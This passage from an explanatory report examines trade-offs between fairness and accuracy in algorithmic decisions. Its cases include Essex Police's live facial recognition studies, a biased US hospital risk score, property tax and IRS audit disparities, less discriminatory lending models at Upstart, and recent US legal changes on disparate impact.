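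Police also use face matching on live video. Cameras, often mounted on vans, compare passers-by with a watchlist of people who are wanted, missing or at risk. An alert may lead an officer to stop someone, so a false match can harm a passer-by. Thirteen of the 43 forces in England and Wales used live systems in March 2026, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology research office.

Essex Police began using Corsight's live facial recognition software regularly in August 2024. The force's early fairness assessment relied on tests of other algorithms, as Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* describes. The force then commissioned two studies of Corsight's software, from the University of Cambridge and the National Physical Laboratory.

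| | Cambridge trial | Laboratory test |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 188 actors | 401 volunteers |
| Setting | Police vans in Chelmsford during live use | Street video recorded in London and Cardiff in 2022 |
| People on the watchlist identified at threshold 55 | 50.7% | 89% |
| Differences in correct identification | Black participants identified more often (significant) | Black men highest at 94%, white men lowest at 86% (not significant) |
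| People wrongly matched | 6, of whom 4 were Black | 3 at threshold 55, of whom 2 were Black |

The Cambridge figure of 50.7% comes from Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. According to The Daily Perspective's *Algorithm Bias Halts Essex Police Facial Recognition Trial* (2026), the system was 27% more likely to correctly identify Black participants than other participants. If a quarter of the people on the watchlist were Black, as in the whole sample, it would have identified about 60% of them and 47% of the others.

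Both studies found a difference in the same direction, but its size differed. One reason may be that a system that finds 89% of people has little room to find one group much more often than another. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) also found that conditions affected correct identification, which ranged from 84% to 93% between filming days, slightly more than it varied between demographic groups. More Black volunteers attended on the day with the best results, which explains part of their higher rate. The Cambridge trial is closer to how Essex used the system, so its result deserves at least as much weight as the laboratory's.

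Both studies found that false matches were rare, but Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) goes too far in saying that neither found evidence of disproportionate false identification. Four of the six people wrongly matched in the Cambridge trial were Black, in a sample that was one-quarter Black, and the researchers thought this unlikely to be due to chance alone. If everyone had been equally at risk, four or more of the six would have been Black only about 4% of the time. The laboratory also found significant differences in false alerts at thresholds of 50 and below. With its full list of 180,000 photographs and a threshold of 50, the false alert rate was 2.7% for Black women and zero for White people.

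The laboratory's verdict on fairness also depends on the length of the watchlist. At a threshold of 50, the laboratory judged the system inequitable with 18,000 people on the list but equitable with 1,800. The shorter list would bring the rate for Black women below 1 in 1,000, the limit that national police guidance suggests for most operations, but would not change the ratio between the groups. That limit is a minimum standard of the kind that Mittelstadt and colleagues favour.

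The force received the Cambridge results first and stopped using the cameras after a deployment on 26 August 2025. In November, the Data Ethics Committee (2025), an independent body that reviews data projects by public services across Essex, advised the force not to ignore either study and to ask the two teams together why their results differed. Essex Police did not explain the difference when they gave their reasons for resuming. They relied on the laboratory's results at a threshold of 55, advice from the police chief scientific adviser, changes by the software company and a review of past deployments. It is unclear whether the laboratory tested the software before or after those changes.

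The adviser, Paul Taylor, rejected thresholds above 55 because they would miss too many offenders. He also thought that lowering the threshold to 51 was not necessarily worthwhile, since it would identify 1.7% more people but add 0.23% to false alarms. The second figure appears to come from the laboratory's list of 180,000 photographs. With a list of 18,000, the increase would be about a tenth as large, so the case for lowering the threshold was stronger than his comparison suggested. But the extra false alarms would probably have affected mostly Black people, which is a good reason to keep the higher threshold.

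Deployments resumed in April 2026. Corsight reports 57 arrests and no false matches among 353,000 faces since then, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. If correct, this is good evidence that passers-by face little risk of a false alert. These figures don't test the Cambridge finding about correct identification, because nobody knows which people on the watchlist walked past without triggering an alert. Only a trial with known participants can measure missed matches, so the force's review of past deployments has the same limitation.

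News reports described the Cambridge finding in different ways. Wilding and Booth wrote that the cameras were more likely to "target" Black people, a word that Essex Police reject because crime data and intelligence determine who is on the watchlist. *Essex Police pauses use of live facial recognition cameras*, by the local radio station Vibe 107.6, said that the cameras identified more Black people than other ethnic groups, which could mean a larger number of people rather than a larger share of those on the list. The European Conservative's headline, *Police Pause Facial Recognition After Higher Accuracy on Black Faces*, is right about people on the watchlist, but the six false matches suggest lower accuracy on Black faces. Corsight AI (2026) presented the laboratory's test as confirmation that its system performs consistently in diverse conditions, although the laboratory had found significant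 differences at lower thresholds and between filming days.

These descriptions also imply different views about whether anyone was treated unfairly. A wanted person has no right to escape, but if white offenders escape more often, the police are enforcing the law unequally. Matt Bland, a criminologist who worked on the Cambridge study, thought this should be investigated further. White people who are missing or at risk, however, are at a disadvantage because the system is less likely to find them.

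### The government's plans

On 4 November 2026 the Home Office announced new laws on police use of face matching. They would require independent testing for bias by age, sex and race, and would let a new watchdog seek an injunction barring any force that broke the rules from using the technology. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) says the framework will also cover other public bodies.

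William Webster, who oversees police use of biometrics as the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans. But in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he noted that they did not explain who would judge whether a particular use was acceptable, or whether the watchdog would have enough resources. The details are to be in the Police Reform Bill, which the government had not yet put before Parliament.

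Compulsory testing would not have prevented the events of 2024, because the laboratory had already tested the Cognitec algorithm and found the bias, and police chiefs knew of a threshold that reduced it. A rule that addressed this failure would require police forces to disclose the threshold they use and each group's error rates at that threshold.

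## When can a system become fairer without becoming less accurate?

In laboratory tests, the Idemia face-matching algorithm was both fairer and more accurate than the Cognitec algorithm it is due to replace. This was possible because Cognitec's algorithm was well short of the Pareto frontier, where no system can improve in either fairness or accuracy without getting worse in the other. Systems that predict human behaviour can also fall short of the frontier if their developers chose a poor label, trained on distorted records, left out useful facts or pursued the wrong objective.

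### A label that measured the wrong thing

Many US health systems use risk scores to choose patients for care management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra help such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a widely used commercial score in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for its programme if their scores were in the top 3%.

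The algorithm did not use race, but at the programme's threshold score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients therefore had to be sicker than white patients to qualify.

The cause was the label. The programme was meant for people with serious health needs, but the algorithm predicted how much a patient's care would cost in the following year. It predicted cost about equally well for both races. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, care cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. However, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty reaching care, lower trust in the health system and differences in how doctors treat Black patients. An accurate prediction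 of cost therefore understated how ill Black patients were, and an auditor who checked the scores only against the label would have found them well calibrated.

The researchers then trained three new models in the same way, each on a different label, and tested them on patients held back from the training. The table shows the share of each outcome that occurred among the 3% of patients with the highest scores.

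| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of chronic conditions | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share of the patients selected. The effect on accuracy depends on what the hospital wanted to predict, since the new selection covered 41% more of the illness but 27% less of the cost. A hospital that wants to help its sickest patients would gain in both fairness and accuracy, while one that wants to find its most expensive patients would lose accuracy.

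Total cost was a questionable label even if the only goal was to save money. These programmes work mainly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital, so avoidable cost is closer to what they can save. The patients selected by the model trained on avoidable cost had more avoidable costs than those selected by the model trained on total cost, and more of them were Black.

In a simulation, the Black share of patients above the threshold rose much more, from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. Because these swaps used each patient's race and actual health, the increase shows the size of the disparity, not the effect of changing the label.

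The widely reported 84% reduction in bias is the drop, in a test on past data, in how much sicker Black patients were than white patients with the same scores. It does not mean that 84% more Black patients received help. The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers tried a label that combined health with cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

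Doctors who reviewed the scores corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health within each band of scores.

### Records that hide one group's successes

The hospital could fix its label because it also had records of illness, but an organisation whose only records are distorted has no better label to switch to. Blum and Stangl (2019) prove in *Recovering from Biased Data* that a fairness constraint can sometimes correct the distortion and make the system more accurate.

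Suppose an employer wants to make offers to applicants who would succeed in a job. Groups C and D have 1,800 applicants each. In each group, 900 applicants look promising and 600 of them would succeed, while 300 of the other 900 would succeed. The best rule is to make offers to the promising applicants in both groups. But the employer's records are missing a random two-thirds of group D's successes. The records of D's promising applicants show 200 successes and 300 failures, so a model trained on the employer's data would reject everyone in D.

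The employer could require that the same share of successful people in each group receive an offer. Researchers call this equal opportunity, and it is the same as requiring equal false negative rates. Rejecting everyone in D would then mean rejecting everyone in C too, which would produce many errors in C's records. Under this constraint, the rule with the fewest recorded errors makes offers to the promising applicants in both groups.

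| | Accuracy in the records | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 70% | 58% |
| Equal opportunity | 67% | 67% |

On the employer's records, the fairness constraint appears to reduce accuracy by three points, but it actually raises accuracy by more than eight. The constraint works because the missing successes are spread evenly, so promising applicants account for two-thirds of the recorded successes in both C and D. The best rule therefore still satisfies equal opportunity in the distorted records.

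The proof also covers successes that someone has wrongly recorded as failures, but it needs strong conditions:

- The two groups must have equal base rates in reality.
- The best rule must be wrong equally often in both groups, and its errors must be random.
- The distortion must affect the disadvantaged group's successes at random.
- The group with reliable records must be large enough, and outcomes predictable enough, to outweigh the distortion.

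The last condition holds for any amount of distortion if, for example, the disadvantaged group is at most a quarter of the population and the best rule is wrong less than a third of the time. The proof also assumes unlimited data.

The choice of fairness constraint also matters. Full error-rate balance would work in the example, but it would fail if the records showed successes in D as failures, because the best rule would then appear to have a higher false positive rate in D. Statistical parity fails even in the example, because promising applicants make up 50% of C's records but only 42% of D's.

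*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to any data distribution, provided that the most accurate rule is fair and robust. This condition is demanding because it assumes that fairness and accuracy do not conflict in reality. The employer's records can't confirm this, since they would look the same if people in D really did succeed less often, in which case the constraint would make the decisions less accurate. Outside evidence is therefore needed to justify using the constraint to improve accuracy. Blum and Stangl, for example, mention crimes that different groups commit at similar rates but are arrested for at very different rates.

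### Better information about homes

Most US counties tax homes in proportion to an assessed value, which should match the price the home would sell for. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (Smith, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) compared assessments with sale prices for 26 million sales between 2018 and 2023. In 98% of counties, assessments were regressive: cheaper homes had higher assessments relative to their prices, so their owners paid too large a share of the tax.

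Missing information is a major cause of unfair property assessments. Buyers can walk through a house, but assessors usually rely on a few facts, such as its size and age. A model with so little information gives very different homes similar estimates, close to the local average. It therefore overvalues cheap homes and undervalues expensive ones. Adding facts that distinguish the homes reduces both errors.

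Smith and colleagues tested this in two experiments. In the first, they gave one model three facts about each home and another model up to 12 more, trained both on past sales, and tested them on the most recent year. Accuracy and fairness both changed significantly in 908 of 2,059 counties, and both improved in 907 of those. The second experiment, which was closer to a practical reform, added public Census data about the neighbourhood, such as income and education but not race, to counties' existing assessments. Both measures changed significantly in 238 of 1,619 counties, and both improved in 229 of those.

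These results are strong evidence that a trade-off is rare when better information has a clear effect, but they don't show that better information always helps. In the second experiment, 85% of counties had no significant change in both measures. The first experiment also began with a deliberately simple model, which left plenty of room for improvement.

The measure of fairness made joint gains more likely as well. It compares assessments with sale prices, so a perfectly accurate assessment is also perfectly fair. Smith and colleagues derive a formula that relates the two goals in property tax. For two models with the same average estimate, with values measured in logarithms, the gain in fairness is proportional to

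increase in the variance of the estimates + decrease in mean squared error

A more accurate model is therefore also fairer unless its estimates are bunched together enough to cancel the gain.

Corrections can make a system more accurate but less fair if they mostly help people who are better off. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed their assessments at four times the rate of owners of the cheapest fifth. A successful appeal usually corrects an assessment that was too high. If most of these corrections go to expensive homes, owners of cheaper homes pay an even larger share of the tax.

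Using the Census data also lowered average assessments in neighbourhoods where more than about 30% of residents were Black, but these averages can't show what would happen to individual Black homeowners. Sale prices may also reflect discrimination. Smith and colleagues cite research finding that appraisers value homes in majority-Black neighbourhoods up to 23% below comparable homes elsewhere. An accurate assessment would reproduce that undervaluation, but it would at least stop the county from taxing owners on more than their homes could sell for.

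### Which tax errors to look for

Sometimes an organisation has adequate data but is looking for the wrong thing. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The IRS does not record race and did not use it to select returns. The estimate is a range because the researchers had no record of race either.

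An important source of the disparity was audits of people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low-income workers. According to Nonprofit Quarterly's *Looking for Tax Money in All the Wrong Places*, Black taxpayers made 21% of these claims but faced 43% of the audits of claimants. Elzayn and colleagues trace much of this gap to a policy decision to prioritize finding excessive claims for refundable credits over other kinds of underpayment. The government pays these credits even to people who owe no tax.

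A simulated system instead selected audits to find the largest total underpayment, while auditing the same number of people who claimed the credit. It audited a smaller share of Black taxpayers and detected more underpaid tax. More of its audits examined business income and deductions, and fewer checked whether a claimant's children qualified. If the aim is to find unpaid tax, the existing system was therefore well short of the frontier.

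The effect on net revenue is less certain than the effect on detected tax, because each audit would cost more and the simulation kept the number of audited claimants fixed, not the budget. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Efforts to Address Equity and Efficiency in EITC Audits* reports that staff can close the average audit of a credit claimant in five hours. If the new audits took ten hours each, the same staff could complete only half as many, and each would have to recover more than twice as much to increase revenue.

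In an earlier version of their study, Elzayn and colleagues found that minimising the "no-change rate", the share of audits that find nothing to correct, also increased audits of Black taxpayers. This rate measures accuracy by counting wrong flags, and ignores the size of the errors. If one return has a 90% chance of a $500 error and another has a 40% chance of a $10,000 error, the first audit is less likely to be wasted, but the second would recover almost nine times as much on average. An agency would therefore find that fairness conflicts with accuracy if it counts wasted audits, but might find no conflict if it counts unpaid tax.

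### Small costs when few people can be helped

A system may also become fairer with very little loss of accuracy even when the label, data and objective stay the same. In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) studied four programmes that could reach only some of the people or places that needed attention.

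| Programme | What the system looked for | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach, Johnson County, Kansas | 500 people at risk of returning to jail | White and non-white people |
| Housing inspections, San Jose, California | Buildings at risk of serious violations | Richer and poorer neighbourhoods |
| School support, El Salvador | 10,000 students at risk of dropping out | Students too old for their grade and others |
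| School crowdfunding, United States | 1,000 requests at risk of going unfunded | Poorer schools and others |

The first three were projects with public agencies, and the researchers designed the fourth around public data. They measured accuracy by the proportion of selected cases that were correct, and fairness by comparing the share of true cases that the system found in each group. At first, this share was 50% higher for white people in the outreach programme, and the disparity between groups of students was as large as 250%.

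To close the gaps, the researchers set a separate threshold for each group while keeping the total number selected the same. They chose the thresholds using past cases and tested them on later ones, as a real programme would have to. The disparities shrank substantially, and the proportion of correct selections changed by less than one percentage point in every programme. None of these changes was statistically significant (p-values from 0.47 to 0.84). That alone doesn't prove that accuracy stayed the same, but a loss of under one point would matter little to most programmes.

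Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that the limited number of places may explain the result. The two-group example supports this. Suppose a flag brings help, and the office can help only 200 people. Choosing at random from the 800 high scorers would select about 150 people in group A and 50 in group B, reaching 21% of the people who need help in A and 12% in B. Selecting 125 and 75 instead would reach 17.5% in each group, and 70% of the selections would still be correct, because everyone selected has the same risk. With 800 places, the office would run out of high scorers in B and have to select low scorers to equalise the shares, which would reduce the proportion of correct selections from 70% to 59%. In this example, equalising the shares starts to reduce that proportion when there are more than about 533 places.

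A limit on places keeps the trade-off between accuracy and fairness small only if the limit is tight. Corbett-Davies and colleagues also fixed the number of people selected when they estimated the trade-off in bail decisions, but their rules detained 30% of defendants, while the programme in El Salvador selected about 3% of students. The two studies also used different measures of fairness, so the number of places may not explain the whole difference between their results. And when Rodolfa and colleagues varied the number of people selected in Johnson County, accuracy was almost the same with and without the adjustment at every number they tried. Limited places are therefore a plausible explanation for the small trade-off, but Rodolfa and colleagues' data have not confirmed it.

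Separate thresholds require the organisation to use group membership in its decisions, and they have to keep working on new cases. In Johnson County, results for Hispanic people varied more from year to year than results for Black people, probably because Hispanic people were only about 11% of the population. Rodolfa and colleagues equalised one rate at a time in programmes that offered help or inspections, so their result is little evidence about meeting several definitions at once, or about decisions that punish people.

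### Testing whether a system can improve

These findings are compatible with the proofs that making a system fairer must reduce its accuracy, because the proofs compare the best possible rules for a fixed outcome, set of facts and measure of accuracy. The hospital and the IRS were pursuing the wrong outcome, and the counties lacked useful facts, so all of them could improve both fairness and accuracy. The frontier estimated from the employer's records was in the wrong place. The programmes that Rodolfa and colleagues studied may already have been close to the frontier, at a point where a large gain in fairness required only a small loss of accuracy.

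Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms*, offer a way to find out whether a particular system has room to improve. Their test starts from the assumption that it doesn't and looks for evidence against this:

1. Divide the data at random into two halves.
2. Use the first half to search for a fairer and more accurate alternative, by any method.
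3. Use the second half to test whether the alternative is more accurate for each group and has a smaller gap between groups. All three improvements must be statistically significant.
4. Repeat these steps several times with new random divisions, and take the median p-value.
5. Conclude that the system can be improved if the median is below half the usual limit, or 0.025 for a 5% test.

Testing on fresh data prevents an alternative from looking good only because it fits the quirks of the first half. Reporting the median across divisions of the data protects against an analyst trying divisions until a lucky one gives the desired answer, then reporting only that one.

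Auerbach and colleagues applied the test to the hospital algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues had studied. They looked for alternatives that also enrolled 3% of patients and did not use race. They counted a model as more accurate if the enrolled patients of each race had more chronic illnesses on average in the following year, and as fairer if the gap between the two races' averages was smaller. The table gives averages over seven splits of the data.

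| | Hospital's algorithm | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic illnesses per enrolled Black patient | 6.5 | 7.6 |
| Chronic illnesses per enrolled white patient | 5.1 | 7.4 |
| Gap | 1.4 | 0.25 |

The median p-value was 0.0001, which is very strong evidence that the hospital could have improved both accuracy and fairness. The gap between the races fell by 82% on average, but that figure is subject to chance. The test supports the more cautious claim that the hospital could cut the gap by 64% without enrolling healthier patients of either race.

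This measure of fairness resembles predictive parity, so infra-marginality could produce a gap between groups even under a single threshold. That objection is weak here because the alternative also identified sicker patients of both races.

When the researchers measured accuracy by the cost of the enrolled patients' care, they found no significant improvement. The algorithm was clearly short of the frontier for predicting illness but may have been close to it for predicting cost. An organisation therefore has to justify its measure of accuracy before it can argue that a disparity is unavoidable.

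A negative result is harder to interpret than a positive one. If the test finds an improvement, it doesn't matter how crude the search was. But if it finds none, the system may be on the frontier, the sample may be too small, or the search may have missed a better alternative. A company that wanted to defend its system could search badly and report that it had found nothing, so a negative result is convincing only if the search used good methods and plenty of data.

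The test also requires outcome records for the people an alternative would select. The hospital knew how ill all its patients became, whether or not they had enrolled. A court has no such records for the defendants it detained (the selective labels problem), so it can't directly test a rule that would release them. Fallah and colleagues point to a 2026 framework by Liu and others for studying the frontier when outcome records are incomplete in this way.

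## Must an organisation adopt a fairer model if one exists?

An organisation that already has a fairer model of equal accuracy has little reason to refuse it. The harder cases are those where the organisation has never looked for one, or where the fairer model seems slightly less accurate. US law deals with such cases through a doctrine called disparate impact, which lets people challenge a neutral-looking practice that burdens a protected group disproportionately. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, describe how a lawsuit proceeds:

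1. The plaintiff shows a disparity, for example that a lender approves a smaller share of women than of men.
2. The lender shows that its model meets a business need, such as predicting default reasonably well.
3. The plaintiff can still win by producing a less discriminatory alternative, which is a model that serves the same need comparably well with a smaller disparity.

### Why equally accurate models reject different people

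Suppose two models score the same 2,000 loan applicants, 1,000 in each of two groups. Model X refuses 600 people in group A and 200 in group B. Model Y refuses 550 in A and 250 in B. The models disagree about 100 people: 50 in A whom only X refuses, and 50 in B whom only Y refuses. If 30 of each 50 would have defaulted, each model is right about 50 of the 100 (30 it refuses and 20 it approves), so the two are equally accurate. But the gap in refusal rates between the groups is 40 percentage points under X and 30 under Y.

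Researchers call this model multiplicity. Black, Raghavan and Barocas defined it in 2022 as the existence of models that are equally accurate at a task but differ internally, according to *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024). It arises because a limited sample of past cases rarely determines a single best formula. Something as arbitrary as the random number that starts the training can decide which of the good formulas a developer gets. No equally accurate system would be fairer than one on the Pareto frontier, but Laufer and colleagues think a developer would need extraordinary luck to reach the frontier on new data.

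Multiplicity also raises a problem for individuals. If one model rejects a loan applicant whom an equally good model would accept, the applicant has lost the loan through an arbitrary choice. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) points out that some arbitrariness can be useful in hiring, because a jobseeker rejected by one employer can try others. If every employer used the same model, the same people would be rejected everywhere.

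### How a search works, and where it fails

To find an alternative, a developer trains many models, which may use different facts, training settings or random samples of past cases. The developer measures each model's accuracy and disparity on cases not used to train it, then picks the model with the smallest disparity among those that are accurate enough. Finally, the developer tests the chosen model on fresh cases.

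Laufer and colleagues ran a simple search of this kind on two public datasets. They drew 100 models at random from a large pool, chose the one with the smallest gap in selection rates, and compared its results on new data with the average for all 100. They repeated this 2,000 times for each type of model. Performance in the table is the share of suitable people selected minus a weighted share of unsuitable people selected. An asterisk marks a change that went in the same direction in at least 95% of the repetitions.

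| Dataset | Type of model | Change in gap (points) | Change in performance (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US incomes | Decision tree | −4.5* | −1.1 |
| US incomes | Logistic regression | −1.7* | −1.9* |
| US incomes | Random forest | −1.0* | +1.2* |
| German credit | Decision tree | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| German credit | Logistic regression | −1.4 | −0.6 |
| German credit | Random forest | −0.6 | +0.3 |

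On the income data, the search narrowed the gap for every type of model, and the random forest also performed better. On the German data, no improvement held up reliably on new cases, which Laufer and colleagues attribute to the small sample and the small initial disparity. The model they chose was the fairest in its set of 100 only 1% to 2% of the time, hardly better than a random pick. An organisation searching in good faith can therefore discard a model that later proves fairer, and Laufer and colleagues argue against punishing it for doing so.

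An organisation may object that unequal base rates make a disparity unavoidable. Laufer and colleagues prove exactly when that is true. For plain accuracy, their result reduces to

highest accuracy compatible with equal selection rates = 1 − d × s

where d is the difference in base rates and s is the smaller group's share of the population. In the two-group example, d is 0.2 and s is 0.5, so the limit is 90%. The system is only 76% accurate, so base rates alone can't excuse its disparity. But the formula doesn't show that anyone could build a better model, because reaching the limit requires knowing everyone's true outcome. With only the two scores on file, statistical parity reduced accuracy to 68%.

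Another objection is that the search for a fairer model is too difficult. Laufer and colleagues prove that finding the fairest possible model is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case. They also prove, however, that an organisation with full information about the population could efficiently get as close to the fairest model as it liked. The difficulty of finding the fairest model is therefore a weak reason for missing a large improvement.

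A more serious difficulty is how a court should test the plaintiff's alternative. Laufer and colleagues imagine a rule that approves exactly the people in a lender's old records who repaid, and everyone who applied later. It has perfect accuracy on the old data and no disparity on the new data, but it is useless because it approves every new applicant. They conclude that a court has to judge whether an alternative would keep its advantages with future applicants. For example, if a lender used a simple formula because it had little data, a court should be suspicious of a complex neural network that seems to perform better.

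The lender may choose between two models that look equally fair during development and later find that it chose the less fair one. Laufer and colleagues think a judgment about whether the lender did wrong should rest on the data available at the time, while all the data are relevant to what it should do next. A court could accept both points by ordering the lender to switch models without holding it liable for its original choice.

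Lenders also know the outcomes only of the loans they made. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) develops a statistical test for whether a fairer alternative exists when outcomes are missing in this way. Like the test that Auerbach and colleagues applied to the hospital algorithm, it starts by assuming that no such alternative exists, so weak data would favour the lender.

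### The Upstart monitorship

One unusually detailed public account of such a search concerns Upstart, a US lending platform. Its model predicts whether borrowers will default or repay early, and partner banks use the results to approve and price loans. In 2020 the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center raised concerns that the model's use of data on applicants' education could disadvantage people of colour, including graduates of historically Black colleges. Upstart and the two groups agreed to let a law firm, Relman Colfax, examine the model and publish reports.

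In *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), Relman Colfax divided each protected group's approval rate by that of a comparison group, and treated a ratio below 0.90 as a disparity large enough to require a search for alternative models. The ratio for Black applicants, compared with non-Hispanic white applicants, was below 0.90, though the exact figure is confidential. The firm found no evidence that any single input acted as a stand-in for race.

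Relman Colfax then retrained the model with many combinations of inputs and settings, and focused on two of the resulting models. Upstart measured accuracy with a confidential error score, where lower is better.

| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error score | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Higher | Higher still, at least 0.90 |
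| Applicants accepting a loan | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |

Relman Colfax gave less weight to the profit estimates because they assume that Upstart's existing model predicts every borrower's risk correctly. In a separate test of predicting default alone, Model 2 did as well as the existing model.

The parties could not agree on whether a loss of 4.8 points left Model 2 comparable. Relman Colfax examined how much the existing model's error varied across five rounds of testing, each of which trained the model on four-fifths of past loans and tested it on the rest. From this variation, the firm calculated a 68% chance that the average error on similar data would fall within 10 points of the reported figure. Upstart had accepted that uncertainty when it adopted the model, so the firm reasoned that an alternative within the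 same range, which included Model 2 but not Model 4, would also meet Upstart's needs.

Upstart instead compared the two models' errors directly on the same borrowers. This is a better way to compare accuracy because some sets of borrowers are hard for any model to predict, and that variation largely cancels out when both models are tested on the same set. Relman Colfax's range also depends on how much testing a lender does. With 15 rounds, it would shrink to about 5 points, and Model 2 would barely fall within it.

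But a reliable difference in accuracy may still be too small to matter. Developers fitted Upstart's model to do well on this measure of accuracy, so most alternatives will do at least slightly worse on it. A lender that insists on equal accuracy will rarely adopt an alternative, and Relman Colfax warned that even an elaborate search for one could then become "window-dressing".

The firm also tested whether small losses persist. A simplified alternative was 8.9 points worse than a simplified version of Upstart's model on loans from the same period as the training data, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. This is weak evidence that small losses shrink once a model is in use, because the firm had used data from 2019 and later to decide which inputs to remove.

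Upstart usually updated its model only if the new one improved the error score by at least one point, enough to justify the cost. This suggests that it did not consider smaller differences worth acting on. Model 2 worsened the score by nearly five points. However, Relman Colfax knew of lenders that would tolerate a 5% fall in a common accuracy measure. Upstart replied that it depended on outside investors who were highly sensitive to accuracy.

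The law did not settle whether an organisation must adopt a fairer model. Under the official commentary on credit rules, the test was whether a less harmful method could "reasonably" meet the business need equally well. Some courts required an "equally effective" alternative, while others required only that it serve the need. Both positions were defensible, and error scores alone could not show which was right. A clearer standard would have specified in advance how much lost profit, or how many additional defaults, a lender must accept for a given reduction in disparity.

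The monitorship ended without agreement on this point, according to Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024). Upstart adopted nearly all the other recommendations, including a search for alternatives whenever a group's approval ratio fell below 0.90. Upstart claimed that its own approach could reduce disparities substantially, but Relman Colfax did not verify this.

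Upstart rejected Relman Colfax's standard for judging future alternatives. A joint announcement, Student Borrower Protection Center's *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report on AI* (2024), gives the impression that Upstart rejected a particular model. But Upstart had updated its system before the analysis of Model 2 was complete, so Relman Colfax never recommended adopting that model.

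### The law in the United States

US law also prohibits disparate treatment, which means discriminating intentionally or using a protected trait explicitly. Relman Colfax explains that, with limited exceptions, a lender may not use race, or a close stand-in for it, as an input to a credit model. Separate thresholds for each group are the most efficient way to equalise many of the rates that matter for fairness, but they are legally risky because a lender that used them would be openly deciding by race. The search at Upstart avoided this problem by using estimates of applicants' race to compare models that did not themselves use race to make decisions.

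The legal basis for disparate-impact claims has weakened since the monitorship. The Supreme Court accepted such claims in employment in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971) and in housing in 2015, but it has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows them. In April 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. He directed agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of the relevant laws, the ABA Banking Journal reports. An executive order can't repeal a statute or overturn a Supreme Court ruling, so workers and tenants can still sue.

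Credit law has changed more, because the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, decided that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not authorise disparate-impact claims at all. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) notes that the regulator had never taken this position in the law's nearly 50-year history. CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) argues that the statute lacks the language about effects that courts have found in other discrimination laws. The earlier regulation relied instead on congressional committee reports, including a Senate report which stated that courts and agencies were free to consider the effects of a lender's practices as well as its motives.

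The new rule, which took effect on 21 July 2026, also bars lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for special credit programmes. During the monitorship, Upstart had proposed a programme for disadvantaged applicants based on where they lived, but the other parties declined to endorse it.

The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in May 2026 to overturn the rule. They did not ask the court to suspend it in the meantime, and the final written arguments are due on 12 January 2027 (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026), so the rule is likely to remain in force into 2027. The Upstart monitors have a stake in the result because BLDS, a firm on the monitoring team, is a plaintiff and Relman Colfax is one of the plaintiffs' lawyers (Public Citizen, *National Fair Housing Alliance v. CFPB*).

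As the CFPB currently reads federal credit law, a lender like Upstart has no duty to look for a less discriminatory model or to adopt one that someone else finds. Mortgage lenders can still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act.

Colorado has also scaled back its AI rules, replacing its 2024 law before it took effect. That law would have required organisations to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the new law, signed on 14 May 2026, drops this duty and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* says the new law focuses on notice, record-keeping and human review. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

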